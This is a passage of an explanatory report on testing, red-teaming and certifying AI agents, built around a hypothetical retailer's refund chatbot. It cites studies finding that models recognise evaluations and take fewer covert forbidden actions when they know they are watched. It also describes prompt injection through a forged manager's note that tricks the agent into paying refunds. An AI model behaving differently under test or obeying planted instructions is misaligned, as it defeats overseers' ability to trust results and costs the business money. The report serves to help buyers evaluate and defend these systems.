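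LLM judges do worse on subtle matters. AIDX tested a chatbot from the Singapore start-up MangaChat that gives emotional support to children and teenagers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* reports that AIDX found its LLM judge good at flagging overtly unsafe replies but less reliable where scoring required clinical judgement, so people reviewed all the automated results.

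The retailer's four customer-service staff could do this reviewing, since they know what an acceptable reply looks like. Marking 300 replies at two minutes each would take them ten hours in total. Shahul E.S., co-founder of the evaluation firm Ragas, advises reviewers to write down a reason for every verdict, because the reasons help the tester correct the judge. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes issued advice on automated scoring for third-party evaluators, among others (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026).

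### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent handles all 300 test conversations correctly. The retailer might conclude that it almost never fails, but the evidence is weaker than that. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple approximation:

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

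If the agent passes all 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because an agent that failed more often would pass them all less than one time in 20. At 10,000 conversations a month, that result is compatible with about 100 bad conversations. An agent with the retailer's actual 50 wrong refunds a month would pass all 300 tests 22% of the time.

Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred test cases, because choosing what to test took up much of the available time. That is enough to expose common faults, which are often the ones worth fixing first. Rare faults require many more cases, and testers can miscalculate how many. Catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, but Guardrails AI's co-founder put the number at about 10,000 in an article within the pilot's report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such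 failure is only 63%.

The retailer can learn more from 300 tests by focusing them on the conversations where failures could cost the most. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly conversations involve a refund request. If the evaluator draws all 300 tests at random from those 1,000 and finds no failures, the result indicates that at most about 1% of them, or ten a month, would fail. It gives no information about the other 9,000 conversations, but failures there could not cost the shop nearly as much.

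The independence of the tests matters as much as their number. If the tester writes 30 basic cases and rewords each in ten ways, the report may count 300 tests. But if all versions of a case pass or fail together, the retailer has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. The effective number of tests is usually somewhere between 30 and 300. A buyer should ask how many separate situations the test set contains.

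The estimate also has a margin of error when some tests fail. Three failures in 300 tests give an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. For the retailer, that range means about 20 to 290 bad conversations a month.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An LLM judge can make two mistakes. It can pass a bad reply or flag a good one. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies that it passes. Epidemiologists face the same problem with imperfect medical tests and use the same correction:

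true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 5% of the agent's replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true failure rate is then (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 2.6%. Among 1,000 replies, 26 are bad and the judge catches 21 of them. It also wrongly flags 29 of the 974 good ones, so more than half of its 50 flags are false alarms. The uncorrected failure rate of 5% is nearly twice the true rate.

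The correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are measured. If staff check 100 good replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged three, the measured specificity is 0.97, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.915 to 0.994. The agent's failure rate could then be anywhere from zero at the low end of that range, where false alarms alone could explain every flag, to 5.5% at the high end.

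A small firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by reading every reply that the judge flags. If the judge flags 5% of 300 test replies, staff have 15 to read, which takes half an hour. Reading them removes the false alarms. The retailer then needs only to estimate the share of failures the judge misses, which staff can do by planting known bad replies among the good ones. If six of the 15 flagged replies are real failures and the judge catches 80% of failures, the true failure rate is about 6 / 0.8 / 300, or 2.5%.

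A reader can also use the judge's error rates to check the tester's work. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 should wrongly flag about nine of 300 good replies. If the report shows no flags among them, either somebody measured the judge's specificity badly or the judge is not working as described.

### Setting a pass mark and writing the report

No standard sets how good a public chatbot must be. At Changi Airport, PRISM Eval, the airport's second tester, found no accepted threshold for "sufficiently robust", so the airport judged the results by its own expectations. AIDX had trouble interpreting Fourtitude's score on its own. It ran the same tests on the chatbot's underlying language model, which at least showed how much difference the added safeguards made.

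A borrowed pass mark can be badly wrong. Guardrails AI's article gives 95% as an example pass rate for a fixed test set, but a refund agent that failed 5% of all its conversations would mishandle 500 a month. The retailer would do better to start from its losses. At £30 each, 50 wrong refunds cost £1,500 a month, and the manager might decide that the shop can accept ten. If the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a month, that is a limit of 1%, and 300 refund tests without a failure would be barely enough to support it. Only the retailer can set this limit, and it should do so before seeing the results, so that nobody is tempted to choose a number the agent has already met.

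In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to explain what they measured, how they measured it and why the method suits the purpose. Readers should be able to judge whether the score measures what it is supposed to and whether the tests reflect real conditions of use. For the refund agent, a useful report would give the date, the model version, the agent's instructions, the policy documents in force, the number of separate situations tested and the judge's error rates. It should also include every failed conversation in full, because a percentage alone doesn't show the contractor what to fix.

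### How long it takes, and whose time it uses

Many of the pilot's projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The case studies vary in how well they record effort, but several give enough detail to compare.

| Application | Tester | Size of test | Tester's time | Client's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's road-safety chatbot | Verify AI | At least 160,000 queries | 38 hours | About 8 hours |
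| Changi Airport's chatbot | PRISM Eval | About 27,000 prompts | About 50 hours | About 50 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer |
| CheckMate's fact-checking service | Advai | About 1,200 prompts | 137 hours | Significant, but no figure |
| MangaChat's chatbot for children | AIDX | 1,070 standard prompts, plus tailored cases | About 20 days | No figure |
| Thai bank's internal assistant | Vulcan | 1,276 test cases | About 2 weeks, fewer than three people | About 4 weeks, two people |

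The number of test cases in an evaluation has little to do with the effort it takes. Verify AI sent over a hundred times as many queries as Advai in less than a third of the time, because software wrote and scored most of them. The AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) reports that Advai's experts spent 115 hours on human evaluation. CheckMate, which is run by volunteers, shows that a small organisation can take part in serious testing, though it still had to explain its risks and arrange access without disrupting the live service.

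The insurer's eight hours are the most encouraging figure for a small deployer. Verify AI's model fees were also low, at less than £1,000. But the chatbot answered from a public document, which Verify AI could use as an answer key, so nobody at the insurer had to write one. Verify AI could see only the chatbot's final replies, so finding the cause of a failure was slow and uncertain. The retailer has no public answer key, and its contractor would need to know the cause of each fault.

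Changi Airport's project is a closer guide. If the retailer's project took 50 hours on each side and the tester charged an assumed £100 an hour, the fee would be £5,000. That is a little over three months of losses from wrong refunds, so the evaluation would pay for itself fairly quickly if it led to a lasting repair. The retailer's own 50 hours would come mostly from the operations manager and the contractor.

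The foundation concludes that human experts are necessary at every stage, and that clients underestimate how much of those experts' time testing will take. These experts know the client's business and need not know AI. So a tester can supply the knowledge of language models that the retailer lacks, but can't replace the manager's knowledge of returns. Testing can also be useful to clients who buy it for reasons other than finding hidden faults. MangaChat's founder wanted to persuade schools and health organisations that its AI was responsible, and NUS's *What is one sentence you wish someone very dear would say* reports that the testing also helped the company find blind spots in its design.

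### When a result no longer applies

A test result describes one version of a system under one set of conditions. Even for that version, it can mislead if the test cases differ from real use. Advai found that standard benchmarks were a poor guide to how well CheckMate's service withstood attacks. Some of MangaChat's problems appeared only as a conversation moved from one stage to the next, so single-message tests would have missed them. Conversations with the retailer's customers also shift, as when someone asks about a delivery, then demands a refund, then gives a different order number.

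A system can even look safe because it fails to understand the test. Vulcan tested the Thai bank's assistant with hostile prompts in several forms of Thai and English. Attacks in Thai spelled with Roman letters succeeded less often, but only because the assistant had not fully understood them. A refund agent that gives vague answers to badly spelled messages would make few wrong payments, but would also leave customers without refunds they were owed.

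Changes to the system are a more common problem. Resaro, another tester in the pilot, reports in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented statements depending on how the application framed its prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, has published an account of a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which small differences in method, including the model version, could affect the results. If the retailer's vendor moves to a newer model in November, or the contractor adds a paragraph to the agent's instructions, the September score is for an earlier version of the agent.

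The remedy is to rerun the tests after every change. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), which describes the British government's testing framework, treats testing as continuous for this reason. The retailer's contract should therefore let it keep the test cases and run them without the tester. A rerun of 300 cases would not reliably detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%, because the expected number of failures would rise only from 1.5 to 3. But it would quickly reveal a large fault, and any case that used to pass and now fails repeatedly is worth investigating.

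A new model can also make an LLM judge less reliable. Leigh Bates of PwC, whose firm tested two banks' applications in the pilot, warns that an LLM judge may be biased if it comes from the same family as the model it is scoring, although PwC had not observed this in its own work. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine LLM judges with those of human experts and found that some judges systematically overrated their own output and that of related models.

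This could hide a real decline. Suppose the vendor switches the refund agent to a model from the judge's own family, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The true failure rate could then rise from 2.6% to 3.5%, or from 260 bad conversations a month to 350, while the judge still flagged 5% of replies. The retailer can ask the tester to use a judge from a different developer and to remeasure the judge's error rates whenever the agent's model changes.

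The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave leading models a mixture of test and real conversations. The models told them apart far better than chance, though not as well as people did, and both did better when the AI was acting as an agent. This matters because recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not.

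Those experiments tested for deception, and nobody knows how far the effect extends to routine matters such as a returns policy. Still, it takes little effort to make a test harder to spot by using real messages and realistic orders instead of a customer called "Test User" with order number 12345. The retailer can also compare the test with live use by having staff read 200 randomly chosen conversations. If the test put the failure rate at 0.5% and staff find six failures in those 200, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the retailer should trust the live sample over the test.

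## What outside red teaming finds and misses

An evaluation runs a set of cases and counts the failures, while a red team searches for failures and follows promising leads. If testers discover that the kitchenware retailer's refund agent accepts one kind of forged note, they will try more forged notes. Suppose they send 400 messages and obtain 12 wrong refunds. That does not mean the agent fails 3% of the time, because ordinary customers don't write like attackers, and another team might have stopped after 40 messages or continued to 4,000.

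The 12 transcripts prove that these failures can happen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof". This kind of red teaming is worth paying for, since 300 ordinary refund requests might not include a forged note. But if a red team finds nothing in two days, the retailer can't infer an upper limit on the agent's failure rate from that.

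### How an engagement runs

Before testing starts, the client and the testers agree on the scope, the rules and a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they can do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends following cyber security practice, in which both sides share responsibility for these choices, because AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms.

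The obvious attacker for the refund agent is a customer with a web browser and a genuine order number. The scope would be much the same as for an evaluation, but would exclude the vendor's servers, because the retailer has no right to let anyone attack them. The rules would restrict testers to the test copy and require them to stop and ring the IT contractor if real customer data appeared.

The wording of the brief affects the results more than a buyer might expect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then tested different instructions in 22,500 simulated attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those with explicit definitions of harm led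 to fewer. The attackers were AI agents, and people might respond differently, but the paper's general conclusion that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery" seems to hold for both. If the retailer asks only for ways to extract refunds, it shouldn't expect the test to show whether the agent gives out customers' addresses.

Testers search for flaws by hand, with software, or both. Software can try thousands of variations on known attacks, while a person may notice that the agent gets confused when an order arrives in two parcels and build on that. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration, but manual approaches sometimes did better on challenges that needed a new idea.

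*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, beat nine of the ten people and cost $59 an hour to run. A version that cost $18 an hour beat five of them, but only 55% of its reports were valid. Both versions used 2025 models, so current automated testers are probably better.

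People and software also missed different things. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an older server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load the page.

False reports are a bigger problem for a client that has no tester to recognise them. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. The retailer should ask for a record showing that the test copy issued the refund, as well as the transcript of each finding.

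Testers then rate the severity of each finding. Lin and colleagues gave eight points to a critical flaw, five to a high-severity one and one to an informational one. They added points for technical difficulty because they wanted to measure skill. A shop should instead rate easy attacks higher, since an attack that anyone can copy is more dangerous than one that takes an expert. The operations manager should help with the rating because they know which products are expensive and how quickly staff would notice a loss.

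After a repair, the tester repeats the attack along with some variations. One repeat isn't enough. If a forged note used to work 30% of the time, ten failures in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, so they are decent evidence that the repair worked. For an attack that used to work 2% of the time, the tester would need about 150 repeats.

### Why two vendors' success rates are seldom comparable

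Red-teaming results often include an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be to get a refund for an order that never existed. Many testers count a goal as achieved if any of their attempts succeeds, so the rate depends heavily on how many attempts they make.

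If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 18% over ten attempts and 87% over 100. Two vendors testing the same agent would therefore report success rates of about 2% and 87% if one tried each goal once and the other tried each goal 100 times.

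Some published comparisons give one attack method many more attempts than another. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a team reported a success rate of 89% for its new method of getting past a model's safeguards, against 31% for an older method. The new method had 392 attempts at each goal, while the older one had a single final output. A method that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

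Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 requests to an older open model 50 times each, with no special technique, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Another team had reported 31% for that model after asking once per request, though it used different settings and a different judge.

The result also depends on the assumption that attempts are independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that attacks succeed one time in 50 on every goal, or that they always succeed on one goal in 50 and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each goal, an attacker would have achieved about 87% of the goals in the first case but still only 2% in the second. A person who learns from each refusal may also do better than the formula predicts.

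For the refund agent, the rate over many attempts matters more, since a dishonest customer can keep trying without penalty. One simple defence would be to pass the conversation to a human after three rejected requests. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt would then have about a 6% chance of success instead of 87%, at least until they started a new chat.

Vendors may also define success differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one attack method on three small open models in several ways. When they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the success rate was 96.0%. When an LLM judge also considered how specific and convincing the reply was, the rate was 2.7%. The attack translated requests into less common languages, and many of one model's replies just translated the request back into English. A vendor testing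 the refund agent would make the same mistake if it counted "let me look into that refund for you" as a successful theft.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't fully solve this, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a judge that judges 80% of their replies correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner complained that automated scores could vary even for the same prompt.

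The choice of goals can also distort the rate. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A vendor whose list contains many easy goals will report a high rate however safe the agent is.

To compare two vendors fairly, the retailer would have to give both the same goals, number of attempts and definition of success, such as a wrong payment on the test copy. The retailer could more simply ignore the rates and compare what each vendor found.

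### How much testers' findings overlap

Two competent testers often find different flaws. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study submitted 69 valid reports covering 49 separate flaws. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The average professional found about seven flaws, or 14% of the total, and the most productive found 13.

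Some of this reflects the size of the network and the short time allowed. The professionals had about ten hours, while most such tests last one to two weeks. Two testers would probably overlap more on a single refund agent, but a small target doesn't guarantee that anyone will find everything. In *Defying the Odds* (2024), 35 people reviewed a few files of blockchain code. Seven found at least one valid flaw, and nobody found them all.

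Independent bug hunters also tend to find different flaws. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that about 12.7% of the software flaws in its data had more than one independent discoverer. The figure ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android.

The testing method can matter as much as the tester. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), researchers and students applied four techniques to the same medical-records system.

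| Technique | Flaws found | Flaws no other technique found | Flaws found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing by hand | 185 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Planned test cases run by hand | 37 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attacks on the running system | 23 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Automated scans of the source code | 823 | 822 | 1.17 |

Only one flaw turned up under all four techniques. The source-code scans found by far the most flaws, but the retailer's tester could not scan the vendor's source code without the vendor's help. Exploratory testing was the fastest, which is encouraging for a buyer who can afford only a few days of a person's time. Automated attacks can also create work for the client, since 2,597 of the 2,862 alerts from one of the two tools were false.

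An automated tester can get different results from the same target. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 attempts by AI models to break into an unchanged system. The most reliable model fully broke in 85% of the time, so a client who paid for a single run with that model would have had a 15% chance of an incomplete result.

### Estimating what nobody found

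Evaluators can estimate how many flaws two testers both missed from how much their findings overlap. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Suppose tester A finds 20 flaws in the refund agent and tester B finds 15, with 5 in common. B has found a quarter of A's flaws. If B finds a quarter of all flaws, then B's 15 are a quarter of the total:

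estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the testers have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 of an estimated 60 flaws, so about 30 remain unfound. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If the testers had three flaws in common, the estimated total would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same flaw.

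The formula assumes that the testers' discoveries are independent, so B is no more likely to find a flaw that A found than one that A missed. In practice, both testers tend to find the easier flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

For example, suppose the agent has 120 flaws. Twenty are easy, and each tester has a 50% chance of finding each one. The other 100 are hard, and A finds 10% of them while B finds 5%. On average, A would find 20 flaws, B would find 15, and they would have five or six in common. The formula would still give a total somewhat under 60, but about 90 flaws would remain unfound.

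When both testers have the same brief and similar tools, the true total is more likely to be above the estimate than below it. If they divide the work, with one looking at refunds and the other at privacy, the estimate would be too high because they would find few flaws in common.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) adds that an estimate like this applies to a static codebase and may have little value if developers change the code quickly. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that the number of undiscovered flaws is small enough to manage. Spring recommends repairing flaws quickly and building resilient systems over trying to find every flaw. For the retailer, that would mean adding the £50 refund cap.

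The retailer could instead estimate how likely the next conversation is to contain a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of conversations sampled. If staff read 200 conversations and three types of failure appear once each, the chance is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if testers check it after every conversation and stop once it is low enough. The basic method requires a random sample of the tasks the system will face in use, so the retailer could not simply apply it to a red team's attacks.

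### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of which AI developers had run on their own models. Many had vague goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. Some testers with little time kept returning to topics where they could easily provoke the model. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with them. The paper concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

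*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teams focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. In *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourced red-teaming firms described their work as simulating attacks to detect technical risks, and the study found that research with users was often overlooked. That omission would matter for the retailer, because a tester who attacks only the chatbot won't discover that employees approve flagged refunds without reading the conversation.

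The main reply is that red teams do find real faults. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that in all six of the 2024 cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, argues for attacking complete systems as well as running safety benchmarks on models.

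Both sides can be right, because the value of an exercise depends on its scope and what happens afterwards. The 2024 study proposed questions for organisers to settle, including which version to test, how much risk to accept, who will make repairs and how to check them.

A small deployer may find these questions easier to answer than a large developer would, because the small deployer's agent does one job and the manager who receives the report can switch off automatic refunds the same afternoon. The manager should decide in advance which findings would justify switching them off, such as any attack that twice extracts more than £50. The criticism applies in full if no finding could change what the shop does.

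### One engagement a year, a change every month

Suppose the retailer pays for red teaming every January, and its system changes once a month because of a new model, policy document or instruction. If each change has a one in ten chance of creating a serious weakness, the chance of at least one before the next engagement is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. A weakness would remain for about six months on average unless someone found it sooner. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but even at one in 50 the chance would be 22%.

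The retailer may not know when the model has changed. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers can update a hosted model without changing the address that customers' software connects to, and they rarely disclose what got worse. Even a model that is better overall may not be safer for the shop. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that an update can raise average accuracy while breaking individual cases that used to work, and that no single signal predicts which cases will break.

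*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security events, especially when an application has access to tools or private data, as the refund agent does. A small shop can't hire a red team every month, but it can rerun the attacks from the last engagement.

*RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh set, and measuring how often the outcome changes, for example from refusing a refund to paying it. If 12 of 300 outcomes change, the rate is 4%, and staff can read those 12 conversations in less than half an hour. They would also need to check the amounts, because this measure doesn't count a refund that changes from £20 to £40.

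Some findings from a January engagement will stay useful longer than others. If the testers find that refunds have no upper limit, the retailer can add a cap that works whichever model the vendor uses next. If they find that a particular forged note fools the agent, that result may not hold after the next update, and a fix that adds a sentence to the agent's instructions may stop working too.

The retailer could therefore get more from five days of testing by using perhaps three before launch and saving two for when the agent gains a new power, such as changing delivery addresses. As with the evaluation's test cases, the contract should let the retailer keep the successful attacks for its IT contractor to rerun. The contractor wouldn't need to know how to invent attacks, but would have to run them each month, recognise a failure and get someone to fix it.

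## Audits and certificates for AI systems

A small deployer often first encounters assurance through a document that its supplier already holds. The company that sells the kitchenware retailer its refund agent might advertise a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate. These cover different things, and the retailer pays nothing extra for them.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
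|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A company's security controls, plus up to four optional areas | How an organisation manages its AI work | An AI agent that the vendor selects |
| Evidence | Records, settings, interviews and samples of past events | Policies, risk assessments, interviews and records | Policies, code, settings and logs, plus thousands of hostile prompts |
| Duration | Usually covers 3 to 12 months of operation | Usually two audit stages, after months of preparation | About 4 to 8 weeks |
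| Renewal | No expiry date, but customers expect a new report each year | Every three years, with annual checks in between | Annual audit, with new tests each quarter |
| What it leaves open | Whether the agent makes correct decisions | Whether the agent makes correct decisions | Whether the agent works with the buyer's own data and settings |

### SOC 2 and the vendor's security

Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports under rules from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The vendor describes its system and lists its controls, which are the steps it takes to keep the system secure, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. The accountant then checks those controls against the AICPA's criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system handles data completely and accurately).

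A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so it is much more informative. Accountants usually test a sample of events. Suppose 100 people left the vendor last year and four of them can still log in. An accountant who checks 25 of the 100 would miss all four 31% of the time. Both types of report give the accountant's opinion, and a Type 2 report also lists each test and any exceptions, or cases where a control failed. A vendor can get a favourable opinion despite a few exceptions.

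For the retailer, a SOC 2 report is decent evidence about how well the vendor protects customers' addresses from intruders, but poor evidence about whether the agent will obey a note forged in the shop manager's name. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks specific to AI agents fall outside SOC 2's scope. Even the processing integrity option helps little, because a payment system can send every refund once, on time and for the exact amount the agent requested, including refunds the shop didn't owe.

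### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation decides which apply and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability".

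The auditor usually reads the documents first, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. If the organisation does not meet a serious requirement, it must correct this before it gets the certificate. A separate standard, ISO/IEC (2025) 42006, sets out what certifying bodies must do, and national accreditation bodies check them. The market is young; the US accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American audit firm.

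The retailer could in principle hold this certificate while its agent made 50 wrong refunds a month. It would have to identify wrong refunds as a risk, give someone responsibility for them and review them regularly, but management could then decide that £1,500 a month was a tolerable loss. An auditor could approve all of this without sending the agent a message. Sensiba, which sells both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 audits, says the ISO standard covers how an organisation manages AI and does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

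The certificate still has some value. A vendor with a working management system should have a contact for reporting faults, a record of model changes and a procedure for incidents, and the retailer depends on the vendor for all three.

### AIUC-1 and the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the retailer wants to know, because certification requires tests of an agent's behaviour. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 and also sells insurance for AI agents. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, likens the standard to SOC 2, which gave start-ups a way to win the trust of large customers.

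According to *What is AIUC-1* by ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, the AIUC-1 standard has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The controls under each requirement depend on what the AI agent can do. ElevenLabs holds an AIUC-1 certificate and contributes to the standard.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists the common risks for customer-service agents that the standard covers, and most have an obvious counterpart at the retailer. One is prompt injection, in which planted text overrides an agent's instructions, as the forged manager's note does. Another is an unsafe tool call, such as refunding an order with no recorded return. The list also includes data leaks, invented answers, harmful replies and failure to hand a conversation to a person.

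Certification begins with choosing which agent to certify. The rest of the process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, according to Schellman, the first accredited auditor. A description on the Cloud Security Alliance's website says that AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents, safeguards and testing procedures, then help to close them. AIUC also runs the technical tests, while an auditor the vendor selects collects the other evidence and writes the report. Sensiba describes this work as a review of the agent's production code, configuration and logs, alongside testing with thousands of adversarial prompts.

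Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other auditors. Sensiba's own accreditation is provisional until it completes an audit under observation. BSI also offers part of the work, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as the audit of operational controls, meaning governance, policies and processes. A BSI audit therefore does not mean that BSI tried to trick the agent.

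AIUC repeats the adversarial tests every quarter, and the vendor's controls are reviewed every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that contributes to the standard. Quarterly tests have an advantage over annual ones. If a vendor changes its agent every month and one change in ten creates a serious weakness, the chance of at least one such weakness appearing before the next test is 72% with annual tests and 27% with quarterly tests. Quarterly tests also cut the average time a weakness lasts from six months to about six weeks, provided that they cover the part of the agent that changed and the vendor repairs the weakness at once.

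The notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, argue that competition cannot weaken the certificate because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial tests or doesn't. This is partly right, but the result depends on the pass mark. An agent that gives way to one hostile prompt in 1,000 would fail about three times in 3,000 prompts, so the buyer needs to know how many failures AIUC allows and how serious they can be. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas, which involve more judgement.

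The vendor's choice of which agent to certify may matter more than any of this. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agents to certify, and which tools, data and settings to include. Schellman advises companies with several agents to start with those that pose the highest risk, but a vendor that wants a certificate quickly has an incentive to start with the lowest-risk ones. It could get an agent certified that only tracks parcels, display the badge on its home page, and sell the retailer a different agent that pays refunds.

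### The dispute over AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites an argument by Zack Korman that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more vendors pass, and it can decide how hard it is to pass. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before it tests them, so it could end up assessing the results of its own advice.

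The founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies. The rating agencies had no such exposure to the bonds they rated. Kvist also told Goldman that insurers have improved safety before, through crash-test standards for cars and testing of electrical appliances. Those precedents support the idea that insurers want good tests, but they don't quite match AIUC's structure. In the United States, for example, many competing car insurers jointly fund a non-profit that runs crash tests and sells no policies.

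How well the reply works depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. According to the podcast notes, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a market where underwriters take on shares of a risk, so other insurers may carry part of it. Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 in fees and premiums from a weak agent and expects the agent to cause $100,000 in claims. If AIUC pays all the claims, it loses $50,000 by certifying the agent. If other insurers pay 70% of them, it gains $20,000. Those insurers would have reason to object, but probably only after some claims had arrived.

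Insurance also gives AIUC no financial reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim, such as a wrongly refused £30 refund that the customer doesn't pursue. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC risks its reputation but not a payout. The founders' argument is therefore most convincing for expensive failures at insured companies, such as a large leak of personal data, and weakest for the small, frequent mistakes that a shop's customers are likely to suffer.

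### New York's compulsory bias audits

Careful companies are more likely to buy voluntary certificates, so compulsory audits are a better test of what paid assurance achieves. The main example is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems.

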